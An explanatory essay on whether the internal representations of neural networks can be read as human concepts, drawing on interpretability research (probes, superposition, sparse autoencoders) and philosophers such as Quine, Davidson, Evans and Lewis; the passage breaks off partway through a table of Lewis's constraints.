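# Can the internal representations of neural networks be read as human concepts?

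## What does it mean to say that a network has a human concept?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image classifiers and translation software. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns, but they do not write down what it learns, which is stored in millions or billions of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers and usually describe the patterns they find in everyday words. In 2024 a team at Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, found a pattern inside one version of Claude that they named after the Golden Gate Bridge. Other teams have found patterns that they read as the sentiment of a text, or as longitude and latitude.

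In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace such readings back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed how a network can spread one concept over many units. Barez, Wu and colleagues also caution that finding information in a network does not settle what one may conclude from it.

### Units, activations and directions

A network consists of simple units stacked in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function g to the sum. Its output is a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. A common g leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors in the network's final outputs.

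The number that a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. The activations of a whole layer, written as a list, form a vector, and all the vectors that the layer can produce make up its activation space. Suppose that a layer has only three units and that a photograph produces the vector (2, 1, 3). A direction is a line in this space, and one can write it as three numbers too, say (0.6, 0, 0.8). To find how far the photograph's vector extends along that direction, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add:

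2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

So the photograph scores 3.6. (The squares of 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1, so the direction has length 1 and does not inflate the score.) A second photograph has a much longer vector, (0, 9, 0), but scores 0. Real layers have thousands of units, but the arithmetic is the same.

A single unit is a special case of a direction, since the score along (0, 1, 0) is just the activation of the middle unit. Every unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so a unit with the weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 would compute exactly the score above. It is therefore reasonable to look at directions to find what a network represents. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that they treat as one piece of representation, whether or not people have a word for it.

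Nothing so far gives 3.6 a meaning. Duede (2023) points out in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that a network's inputs and outputs have meanings because people assigned them. An input may stand for somebody's height in centimetres, for example. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers in between. If photographs of dogs score high along the direction and all other photographs score near zero, a researcher would be tempted to label the direction "dog".

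### What the label could be claiming

A researcher who says that a network has the concept *dog* may mean only that one can tell from its activations whether a dog is in the picture. The researcher may instead mean that the network uses this information, or that a direction in its activation space represents the human concept *dog*. People conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

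Showing that a network's activations carry information about a property is easy, and it is very weak evidence that the network has the corresponding concept. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use grammatical number as an example. Researchers run a language model on sentences with known singular or plural subjects, record a layer's activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations carry the information. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) contains a proof that the word vectors inside models such as BERT hold as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The model computes its vectors from the sentence, so it cannot add information, and under a mild assumption it loses none. The printed sentence therefore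 passes the same test, even though it has no concept of a plural. Success with a probe restricted to one direction shows somewhat more, because it means that a later unit could pick up the information with a single weighted sum.

To show that a model uses information about grammatical number, researchers have to remove that information from the activations, changing as little else as they can, and check whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which the verbs did stop agreeing. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires that the activations can be wrong. In her toy example, a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can test this by checking whether a probe reads "verb" from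 the activations, then shifting them towards "noun" and seeing whether the model now accepts the sentence.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against this last requirement, the capacity for error, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a success or a failure on its own. That may be right for deciding whether something is a representation at all. But the capacity for error is hard to do without when deciding *what* a state represents, because a state that can never be wrong about dogs represents only whatever activates it.

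The claim that a network has a human concept is stronger still. A human concept lets a person sort things under a heading and draw inferences about them. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Even by this generous standard, a "dog" direction would have to pick out odd dogs as well as typical ones, and the network would have to connect it with being an animal and having four legs. There would also have to be a standard for correct application that does not depend on the network's own output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) raises this point about the Golden Gate Bridge feature. When researchers steered Claude by increasing its activations along that feature's direction, the model described its own physical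 form as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what Claude writes, but not whether the feature is about the bridge or about, say, a style of text in which the bridge comes up. *From Found to Designed* (2026) states that the features researchers recover "fall far short of human concepts", which have a hierarchy and combine to cover new cases.

### The airplane in the hangar

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a case where labelling units with a human concept seems about as safe as it can be. David Bau and colleagues studied a network that sorts photographs by scene. Its categories included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane". For each unit, the researchers compared the image regions that activated it most strongly with regions that a separate program had marked as objects. Some units matched "airplane", and the researchers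 concluded that the network had learned the concept in the process of learning to recognise hangars.

Räz holds that having a concept is a matter of abilities and requires no consciousness. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the collection of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes inferences such as the one from "cat" to "animal". Even by this undemanding standard, he doubts the airplane label. The marking program worked from a fixed list, so a concept missing from the list could never be chosen. Letting people inspect the images removes that limit but leaves a worse problem, because where people see a plane, the network may register "a shiny tube with horizontal bars", and the two appear together in photographs of hangars. Räz connects this with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that the evidence never determines what a word refers to.

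A photograph of a silver railway carriage might separate those two readings, but other readings will always fit any finite set of pictures. Freiesleben shows how easily this happens in practice. If basketballs are the only orange things in the pictures that define "basketball", the resulting direction may just as well represent orange. Räz suggests checking whether several independent methods agree, and building artificial image sets in which the parts of things are labelled too, but these are partial remedies. He does not deny that networks have concepts, and he sees evidence that they learn relations between them, such as the fur and paws that help with both cats and dogs, but he doubts whether anybody can reliably tell which concepts they are.

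Freiesleben criticizes the reasoning that makes such labels feel natural. The reasoning is that networks now do things that only people could do before, that people do them with concepts, and that networks must therefore have developed the same concepts and must store them somewhere one can point to. The step from "same task" to "same concepts" is weak because a network could tell sweaters from shoes by their shape, by pleats and laces, by a texture that no person would notice, or by the backgrounds in one particular collection of photographs.

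Freiesleben finds strong evidence that networks predict well and mixed evidence that they learn human concepts. People can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, which supports the claim because it shows that what the network learned is not specific to one dataset. However, noise that no person can see is enough to make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. He finds very little evidence that single units store the concepts. He argues that a part of a network that represents a concept should become active when instances of the concept appear, and that removing it should damage what the network does with the concept. By his reading of Bau's results, even the best example units overlap with the marked regions by at most 30 per cent (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together), and the threshold for a match was 4 per cent. In one network, as many as 37 units meet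 that threshold for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on a class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

Freiesleben infers from this that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. That is a guess, and not obviously right, since units that back each other up could look dispensable one at a time and still matter together. The numbers do undermine the idea that each concept has its own unit. They are compatible with concepts being directions spread over many units, which is what much of the field went on to look for. Barez and colleagues date the extraction of features from networks with billions of weights to mid-2024, after both Freiesleben and Duede had written. The two tests apply unchanged to directions, but they test only for information and use, so a direction for shiny tubes could pass both.

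### Where content could come from

To decide between the airplane and the tube, one needs some account of what gives a state its content. Philosophers have several.

The simplest account appeals to information. It holds that a state in a network is about whatever it reliably occurs with, just as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that, on this view, probes bear directly on representation and nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But the account has trouble explaining how a state could be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, retell the version of this problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. In poor light, a horse sets off the state that dogs usually set off. If the state is about whatever sets it off, then it means "dog or horse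 in poor light", and it was not mistaken about the horse.

Other views focus on the state's role in processing, meaning which other states lead to it and what follows from it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend this approach for language models, noting that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" mean something although neither refers to a clear object in the world. Text contains plenty of evidence about how such ideas relate to each other. Millière and Buckner raise two problems. If every connection contributes to meaning, a change to any connection could alter all meanings at once, and it is hard to derive the conditions under which a sentence is true from relations among symbols.

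A third answer is based on causal history, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used to explain how words refer. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of speakers leads back to someone giving him that name. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and the words in that text were already part of such chains.

Another view appeals to function. It holds that a state is about what it is supposed to respond to, as determined by a history of selection, so responding to the horse in poor light counts as a mistake. The standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a man, assembled by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He behaves like the man but has no history and so, on this view, no thoughts about anything. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's answer, that such a creature's states would come to be about things once it began to learn from feedback.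 This answer suits networks, which learned rather than evolved, but it is less clear what their training selected for. Millière and Buckner note that training to predict the next word seems to give a state functions only within language, whereas later training on people's preferences, which favours factually accurate answers, could give it functions that concern the world.

Of the four accounts, the one based on function best explains error, and developers can at least inspect how they trained a network. But it still does not establish that the airplane unit represents airplanes. Training kept that unit because it helped the network recognise hangars. If every airplane in the training photographs was also a shiny tube with horizontal bars, the training history gives no more reason to read the unit as "airplane" than as "shiny tube with horizontal bars".

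### Do a model's words mean anything?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a language model's output has no meaning. They reason that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

To show that meaning requires intentions, they describe a speaker, Sita, who sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". What she said seems false, even though everyone around her can see what the object is, and only her intention can make it false. They argue that the point generalises because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages, so something about the speaker must tie it to one. The intention need not be conscious, as long as her concept of the flying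 mammal explains why she used the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even this. They point out that software splits the text into fragments chosen for efficiency, many of which mean nothing, and that training rewards only the prediction of further fragments. They add that "bat" receives the same vector whether it means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. This last point is true only where the text enters the network. As Millière and Buckner describe it, a word's vector starts out generic and each layer refines it using the surrounding words, so later activations can differ between a bat in a cave and a bat at a cricket match. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that any set of vectors allows many interpretations. But so do the states of Sita's brain, unless something fixes their content. If something does, the question is whether training could do the same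 for a network.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model could borrow reference through the causal history of its words, as people do. If Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even if she knows nothing else about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's condition that a borrower must intend to keep the reference. Someone who decides that "Napoleon" would suit a pet aardvark has not borrowed the name's reference. Steffen Koch replies that a model's design can take the place of that intention if the model is built to continue existing patterns of use, and Jessica Pepp drops the requirement.

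Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a model may follow the logical rules for "and", which matters to those who think a word's meaning lies in its role. But they reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same table of ones and zeros without expressing anything. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models with photocopiers, since a copied book keeps its meaning although the copier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves the text while a model responds to statistics. If English words had meant wildly different things but the training text had stayed the same, the model would have come out the same. That is true, but people whose words meant different things would have written different sentences, so the training text would have changed too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the outputs seem meaningful because readers pretend a competent speaker produced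 them, and readers often learn something true by doing so. They call the result "ersatz" meaning.

Their second premise depends on what is inside the network. They define an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to the things in some domain and whose properties vary with the properties of those things. Millière and Buckner describe a small model, Othello-GPT, that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they changed the activations to flip one square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. Later work suggests that the model tracks the board with a patchwork of local rules, but this still comes close to the definition, at least for a board of 64 squares. We need experiments, rather than the argument from intentions, to find out whether large models contain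 anything comparable for bats and bridges.

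## Must meanings be built from a finite, learnable vocabulary?

Othello-GPT only has to keep track of 64 squares. Language has no such fixed list, because people keep producing sentences nobody has produced before, and others understand them at once. Philosophers usually explain this by saying that speakers learn a limited stock of meaningful parts and some rules for combining them. Many interpretability researchers have hoped to find something similar inside networks, a stock of features from which the network builds everything it represents. If they are right, reading a network is largely a matter of listing its features and working out what each one means.

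### Davidson's argument from learning

Donald Davidson's "Theories of Meaning and Learnable Languages" (1965) gives the classic argument that meanings must be built from a finite vocabulary. People have limited memory and time, yet anyone who knows English can understand indefinitely many sentences. This is possible if the meaning of each sentence depends on a finite number of words and ways of combining them, because a person can learn those in a finite time and work out the rest. Otherwise, however many sentences a learner mastered, there would be others whose meanings did not follow from anything learned so far, and nobody could ever learn the whole language. Since people do learn English, it must have finitely many basic meanings and finitely many rules for combining them, a requirement known as the learnability constraint.

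The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives a simple example with two rules. One joins a name and a verb to make "Socrates sits", and the other joins two sentences with "and" to make "Socrates sits and Plato stands". Because the rule for "and" applies to its own results, a learner with both rules and a handful of words can understand sentences of any length.

Davidson admitted that the argument rests on facts about people. They do not suddenly start to intuit meanings without any rule, each new word or rule takes them time to learn, and their lives are finite. He used the constraint to argue against particular theories of language. One theory of quotation, for example, treats every quoted expression as a name with no meaningful parts. On this theory, English would contain a separate name for each of the infinitely many expressions someone might quote, and a learner would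 have to learn every one.

Pagin (2019) shows in *Compositionality in Davidson's Early Work* that the argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that English contains infinitely many sentences with different meanings, which nobody can observe. A very large finite number may serve just as well, since nobody could learn a trillion sentences one at a time either. The second gap is harder to close. To understand a new sentence, a speaker must be able to compute its meaning from something finite, but the language need not be compositional for this to be possible. In a compositional language, the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. The speaker's computation might also use the words themselves, so that swapping a word for an exact synonym could change what the sentence means. Pagin thinks that Davidson took compositionality for granted and argued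 only that a theory of meaning should show how it works. *Davidson on learnable languages* (1978) disputes even this more modest claim, on the grounds that Davidson never showed that such a theory is needed to explain how people learn a language.

Stephen Schiffer went further in *Remnants of Meaning* (1987). He imagined Harvey, a robot that thinks in an inner code. A finite program converts each English sentence Harvey hears into a sentence of the code, based on the words and their order. The program can convert new sentences, but no step in it specifies what a word means. Schiffer concluded that understanding a language does not require a compositional theory of meaning. One can object that this only moves the problem to the code, since we still have to explain what its sentences mean.

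A trained network resembles Harvey. It has finitely many weights, it learned from a finite amount of text, and it can handle sentences that were not in that text. It therefore meets the valid part of Davidson's demand, but this does not show that it has a vocabulary, because a weight is not a basic meaning.

### A language of 100 sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans devised a tiny language to show what would settle the matter. It has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. Sentences with "a" are about John and those with "b" are about Harry, while "F" means that the person is bald and "G" that he is happy.

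One theory of this language has 100 axioms, one for each sentence. Another has 20 axioms, one for each word, and a rule that a sentence is true if the person named has the property described. Both give the 100 sentences the same meanings, so nobody could tell from a fluent speaker's use of them which theory the speaker embodies. Quine raised this difficulty against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had credited speakers with unconscious knowledge of grammar. If several sets of rules fit everything a person says, it is unclear what makes it true that one of them guides the person.

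Evans answered that the theories differ about causes. As Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, Evans took unconscious or "tacit" knowledge of a language to be a set of dispositions, so the right theory has to match the physical structure that produces them. That structure affects learning. Someone taught the ten sentences that contain "a" and the nine others that contain "F" has met every word. If they embody the word axioms, they can work out the remaining 81 sentences, but if they embody the list, they have to learn those one by one.

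The structure also affects how people forget. A speaker with the word axioms who forgets the one for "a", the name for John, loses ten sentences at once, whereas a speaker with the list can lose "John is bald" and keep "John is happy". Loss is weaker evidence than learning, because a single injury could also wipe out all ten list entries about John if the brain stored them side by side.

Researchers have to wait for such patterns to turn up in people, but they can produce them in a network by altering the component that supposedly handles "a" and running all 100 sentences again. If the network embodies the word axioms, the ten sentences about John should change in the same way and the other 90 should not change. If it embodies the list, no single component will have this effect. Researchers can also leave some sentences out of the training data and check whether the network handles them anyway.

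### Tacit knowledge in language models

In 1990, Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into three conditions for networks. First, people must be able to describe the network's inputs and outputs as meaning something. Second, where several input-output pairs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the network must produce all the outputs, which Davies calls causal systematicity. Third, those inputs must share a property that leads the network to process them with that mechanism. Davies calls this last condition syntactic structure, though it has nothing to do with grammar.

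He thought networks would fail it. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of activation in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", and he saw nothing that all such patterns share. Budding (2025) replies in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the patterns need not have anything exactly in common. Language models give similar words similar vectors, and she argues that this similarity is enough for a model to process related inputs in the same way.

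Her main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disturbed a model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris", then restored them bit by bit to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to parts of the middle layers that seem to work like a lookup table, with a pattern for the tower as the key and a pattern for its stored properties as the value. Meng and colleagues then changed the weights so that the same key retrieved a new value, such as one for Rome. The new location usually carried over to differently worded prompts, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. If the model had memorised each wording separately, the edit would have changed its answer to only one of them.

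Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over, and others changed unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits in the places the restoring procedure had picked out. A successful edit therefore shows that researchers can change a fact by editing that part of the network, but not that the model stores the fact there.

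Meng and colleagues' results support one mechanism per fact better than one mechanism per word, which is another reason for caution when looking for a vocabulary. Different wordings of one fact about the Eiffel Tower correspond to a single sentence of Evans's language. A component for the tower itself would be like the axiom for "a", and changing it should also alter what the model writes about the tower's height, age and builder. Meng and colleagues were trying to avoid that kind of effect.

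Another reply to Davies may be better than closeness. Suppose that "coffee" produces the vector (5, 2, 0) in one phrase and (1, 2, 7) in the other. The vectors are far apart, but both score exactly 2 along the direction (0, 1, 0). A later unit that computes this score would respond to coffee equally in both phrases, so the inputs would share an exact property. This reply depends on whether networks actually use directions in this way.

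### Fitting three features into two dimensions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features as directions. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak form, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak form, but finding many directions that work does not show that the network uses nothing else.

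Researchers often also assume that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both this assumption and the strong form are true, the network has something like Davidson's vocabulary, and a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe everything the network computes.

The catalogue would have to be much longer than the number of dimensions in a layer. Networks can get round this limit through superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions. Two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

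(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding the products gives −0.5 (after rounding). So a feature active at strength 1 adds 1 to the score along its own direction and subtracts 0.5 from the score along each of the others. If the next layer turns negative numbers into zero, the results are as follows.

| Active features | Scores along the three directions | After negative scores become zero |
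|---|---|---|
| First at strength 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second at strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First at strength 1, second at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone can be read out perfectly. Two features active at full strength interfere, and each appears to be active at half strength. A weak feature can vanish next to a strong one, and three equally active features cancel out completely.

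The network gains more than it loses from this if the features rarely occur together. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then about 99 per cent of the inputs that activate any of them activate only one. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, and any two of those interfere much less than these do. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied small cases of this kind in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They describe superposition as a way for a network to simulate a larger one that has a separate unit for each feature.

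### Six features or nine

To recover features from superposition, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary of directions. Smith doubts that a bigger dictionary always gives a better understanding. He imagines a network that represents circles, triangles and squares, each in red, blue or green. The network might use six features, one for each colour and each shape, and combine them. A sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary could instead learn nine features, one for each combination. The nine have an advantage in training because a blue square then activates one entry instead of two.

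This is Evans's language on a smaller scale. The six features correspond to the 20 word axioms, and the nine correspond to the list of 100. So a sparse autoencoder can produce a list even when the network itself works with parts. Smith notes that a large enough dictionary could have one entry for every item in the data, and he compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name. Evans's learning test would help here, because one could train a network on every combination except green triangles and then check whether it treats a green triangle as both green and a triangle.

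Some features may have a clear function and still make no sense to someone reading a dictionary of features. A computer program that repeats a step a fixed number of times keeps a counter. If a network did the same, one of its directions might hold the count, but nothing in the input text would correspond to it, so researchers who looked only at which texts activate the direction would not understand it. Smith does not claim to have found such a counter, but he did find features in small models that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural when the models processed relative clauses. These features seemed to have a narrower role in the texts that activated them most, so a single label would miss one of the two roles.

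Smith's most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player can know how knights move without having the rule written down anywhere in the brain. If the player did look up the rule, something would have to apply it, and if that always required looking up another rule, the process would never end. Some machinery must therefore produce the right behaviour without consulting a rule. A network could likewise know something without having a feature for it. Dennett, like Davies, calls such knowledge tacit, but he requires less for it than Davies does, since he allows the behaviour to come from a jumble of separate mechanisms.

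In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have said more confidently that the strong hypothesis was wrong. He asks how a feature for a concept could explain a model's understanding of that concept, since we would still have to explain how the feature "understands" it. He also reports that researchers have largely moved away from the strong view and now use sparse autoencoders more as a tool for exploration. His argument rules out explaining everything a network can do by listing its features, but how much the features contribute has to be determined case by case.

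### Days of the week on a circle

Smith cites one finding that counts directly against the strong hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the months of the year in another. The models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers changed the activations to move a day around the circle, the answers changed accordingly.

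A circle suits arithmetic with days of the week. Seven equally spaced days are about 51 degrees apart, so adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees. From Sunday, that turn passes Monday and ends at Tuesday, with no special step for the end of the week. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, those two neighbouring days would be as far apart as possible.

Describing a circle takes two directions, and neither means much by itself. Along the direction that points to Monday, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, so this score does not distinguish them. A dictionary with seven entries, one for each day, could reproduce all seven points, but its entries would not record the order of the days, which the model uses to calculate. Allowing features with two or more dimensions can rescue the hypothesis and seems reasonable, but it gives up the idea that every basic item is a single direction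 with its own meaning.

### Do features make up the meanings of words?

Davidson's argument requires a finite stock of words, but their meanings need not be made of smaller ones, so "king" could be a basic item. The idea that "king" breaks down into parts such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader* comes from a different project, which Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor defended in 1963 and Fodor later rejected. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers whether the features of language models might revive it.

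Grindrod prefers holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. Language models place words with similar meanings close together, and on his view a word's meaning depends on which neighbours it has, not on its position in one particular space. "King" would get its meaning from being close to "queen" and "prince", among many others. Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that this approach leaves no principled way to choose a measure of similarity.

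Sparse autoencoders rebuild the activations for a word by adding features together, and the obvious argument for the rival view is that these features must therefore be parts of the word's meaning. Grindrod answers with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical and could be used to assemble different words. The strips would be parts of the printed shapes and have nothing to do with what the words mean.

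Grindrod then examined a sparse autoencoder for a small model. He found only four features that were noticeably active on the word "growing" in "growing grim about the mouth", a phrase from the opening of *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow" and another to the ending "-ing". A third seems to be connected with the first person and the passage of time, and the fourth appears to respond to verbs that go with parts of the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence well, but the feature for "grow" carries nearly all of the meaning and is hardly simpler than the word itself. A random sample from a larger model included features for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations, which are also unlikely building blocks for other meanings.

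The way sparse autoencoders learn makes this worse. Suppose one feature responds to women's names and another to the name "Lily". Both would be active on "Lily", but training discourages features from being active together, so the dictionary may end up with a feature for women's names other than "Lily". Newer sparse autoencoders reduce the problem by training some groups of features to be more general. Grindrod sampled features from these too and still found little that looked like a basic meaning. He also points out that if *royal* is part of the meaning of "king", a network can activate it at half strength, but it is hard to say what half of being royal would add to a meaning.

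These arguments are convincing against treating current dictionaries as lists of basic meanings, but they don't show that networks have no such meanings. The faults Grindrod describes come largely from the training method, and he accepts that better methods may exist. His own proposal to add features to the network of related words also has a problem, because it requires separate, countable features and there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod replies that nobody would expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. But that is an intuition about what people find meaningful, and a language model might well use directions for which people have no word.

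Holism also leaves the meaning of sentences unexplained. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, with the same relations to other words, so we still need rules to work out what each sentence means. One can accept both views, as Davidson did. He thought that speakers build sentences from words and that an interpreter can only work out the meaning of one sentence along with many others.

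Composition also makes mistakes easier to catch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an interpreter who takes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" (snow is white) to be true if and only if grass is green. Both are true, so this sentence alone does not reveal the error. But if the interpreter made the error by reading "Schnee" as "grass", it will affect every sentence that contains the word, and it will show when a German speaker points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee!" An interpreter who works from a list of whole sentences can't catch errors this way, and neither can a researcher whose dictionary has unrelated entries for "blue square" and "blue circle".

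## How much agreement must an interpreter assume?

A German speaker who points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee!" refutes the theory that "Schnee" means grass only if he can tell snow from grass. If "Schnee" meant grass and he mistook the snow for grass, he would say the same thing. It is hard to say what rules out this implausible possibility, because we learn what people believe mostly from what they say. An interpreter therefore has to assume some agreement with the speaker before anything he says can count as evidence. How much she assumes matters for neural networks too, because anyone who labels a feature also decides when the feature is wrong.

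### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai!" As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the linguist reasons that she would say "Lo, a rabbit!" in his place, so she tries that as a translation. If speakers accept "Gavagai!" when a rabbit is in view and reject it otherwise, her translation of the whole sentence is well supported.

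The trouble begins when she splits sentences into words. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of a rabbit, so the noun could mean "rabbit" or "attached rabbit part", and pointing won't settle which. She might point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. An ear and a foot are different parts, so a "yes" seems to show that the word means "rabbit". But she first had to translate the speakers' word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", then "yes" is also correct if "gavagai" means "attached rabbit part". She can keep either reading if she adjusts the rest of her dictionary to fit.

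Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, meaning that several incompatible translations fit all possible evidence and no further fact decides between them. This differs from ordinary ignorance, which a linguist can remedy by gathering more evidence, such as by observing how speakers react to a hare. Ellis, in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, stresses that Davidson, who accepted indeterminacy, did not mean that the interpreter has too little evidence. Each of the best theories captures everything relevant there is to capture.

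Quine concluded from this that there is no fact of the matter about what words mean. Davidson thought that meaning is what the competing theories have in common, and that choosing between them is like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison works well for rabbits and rabbit parts, because a rule converts one dictionary into the other, just as a rule converts 68°F into 20°C. It works less well when two readings disagree about whether the speaker has made a mistake. Sparse autoencoders raise this issue in practice because they can produce different dictionaries for the same network.

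### One observation, two unknowns

Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that people hold true and the circumstances in which they do so. Suppose a speaker holds "Gavagai!" true whenever a rabbit passes. The sentence might mean that there is a rabbit, and he believes that there is one. Or it might mean that there is a fox, and he believes that the animal is a fox. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector" of two forces, meaning and belief. The interpreter sees only the result, and she can't work out either the meaning or the belief without knowing the other.

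Ellis traces Davidson's solution to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who faced a similar problem in his work on decisions. The solution is to hold one unknown fixed while solving for the other. The interpreter provisionally assumes that the speaker believes what she would believe in his place, then works out from the circumstances what his words mean. This is the principle of charity, which has two parts.

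Coherence requires the interpreter to assume that the speaker mostly reasons logically. She can then look for his words for "not" and "and" by checking how a word affects which sentences he accepts together. If he never accepts both a sentence and the same sentence with "na" added, "na" may well mean "not". Correspondence requires her to assume that he is mostly right about what is in front of him. This assumption is strongest for sentences like "there goes a rabbit" and much weaker for sentences about gods or the causes of disease, where a reasonable person could be wrong in many ways.

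Davidson thought an interpreter has to be charitable, because somebody whose sentences showed no consistency and no connection with his surroundings would not be saying anything at all. He also left room for mistakes, writing that "Error is what gives belief its point." If the speaker shouts "Gavagai!" at a brown hat in long grass, the interpreter does better to conclude that he mistook the hat for a rabbit than to change her translation to "rabbit or brown hat".

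Ellis accepts that an interpreter might have to proceed like this but questions Davidson's conclusion that beliefs are therefore by nature open to interpretation. Ellis argues that this only follows if one already assumes that minds can be interpreted, and he finds no independent support for that assumption in Davidson's work. The assumption carries little risk with people, because we have plenty of practice interpreting them. But a network's internal states might guide its behaviour without forming a largely true and consistent set of beliefs, and charity would then make those states seem more coherent than they are.

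### Solving for Karl

David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) poses a more general problem, closer to the one facing somebody who studies a network. Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history, what goes on in his head and what would happen to him in other circumstances. We have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences from these facts. Lewis wanted to know how, and to what extent, the physical facts fix the others, not to advise investigators. He proposed six constraints.

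| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what, by our lights, he ought to |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, so that he chooses an action with the highest expected value |
| Truthfulness | If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants not to say it unless a lion is present, and he expects the same of others |
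| Generativity | Finitely many rules, preferably simple ones, give the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

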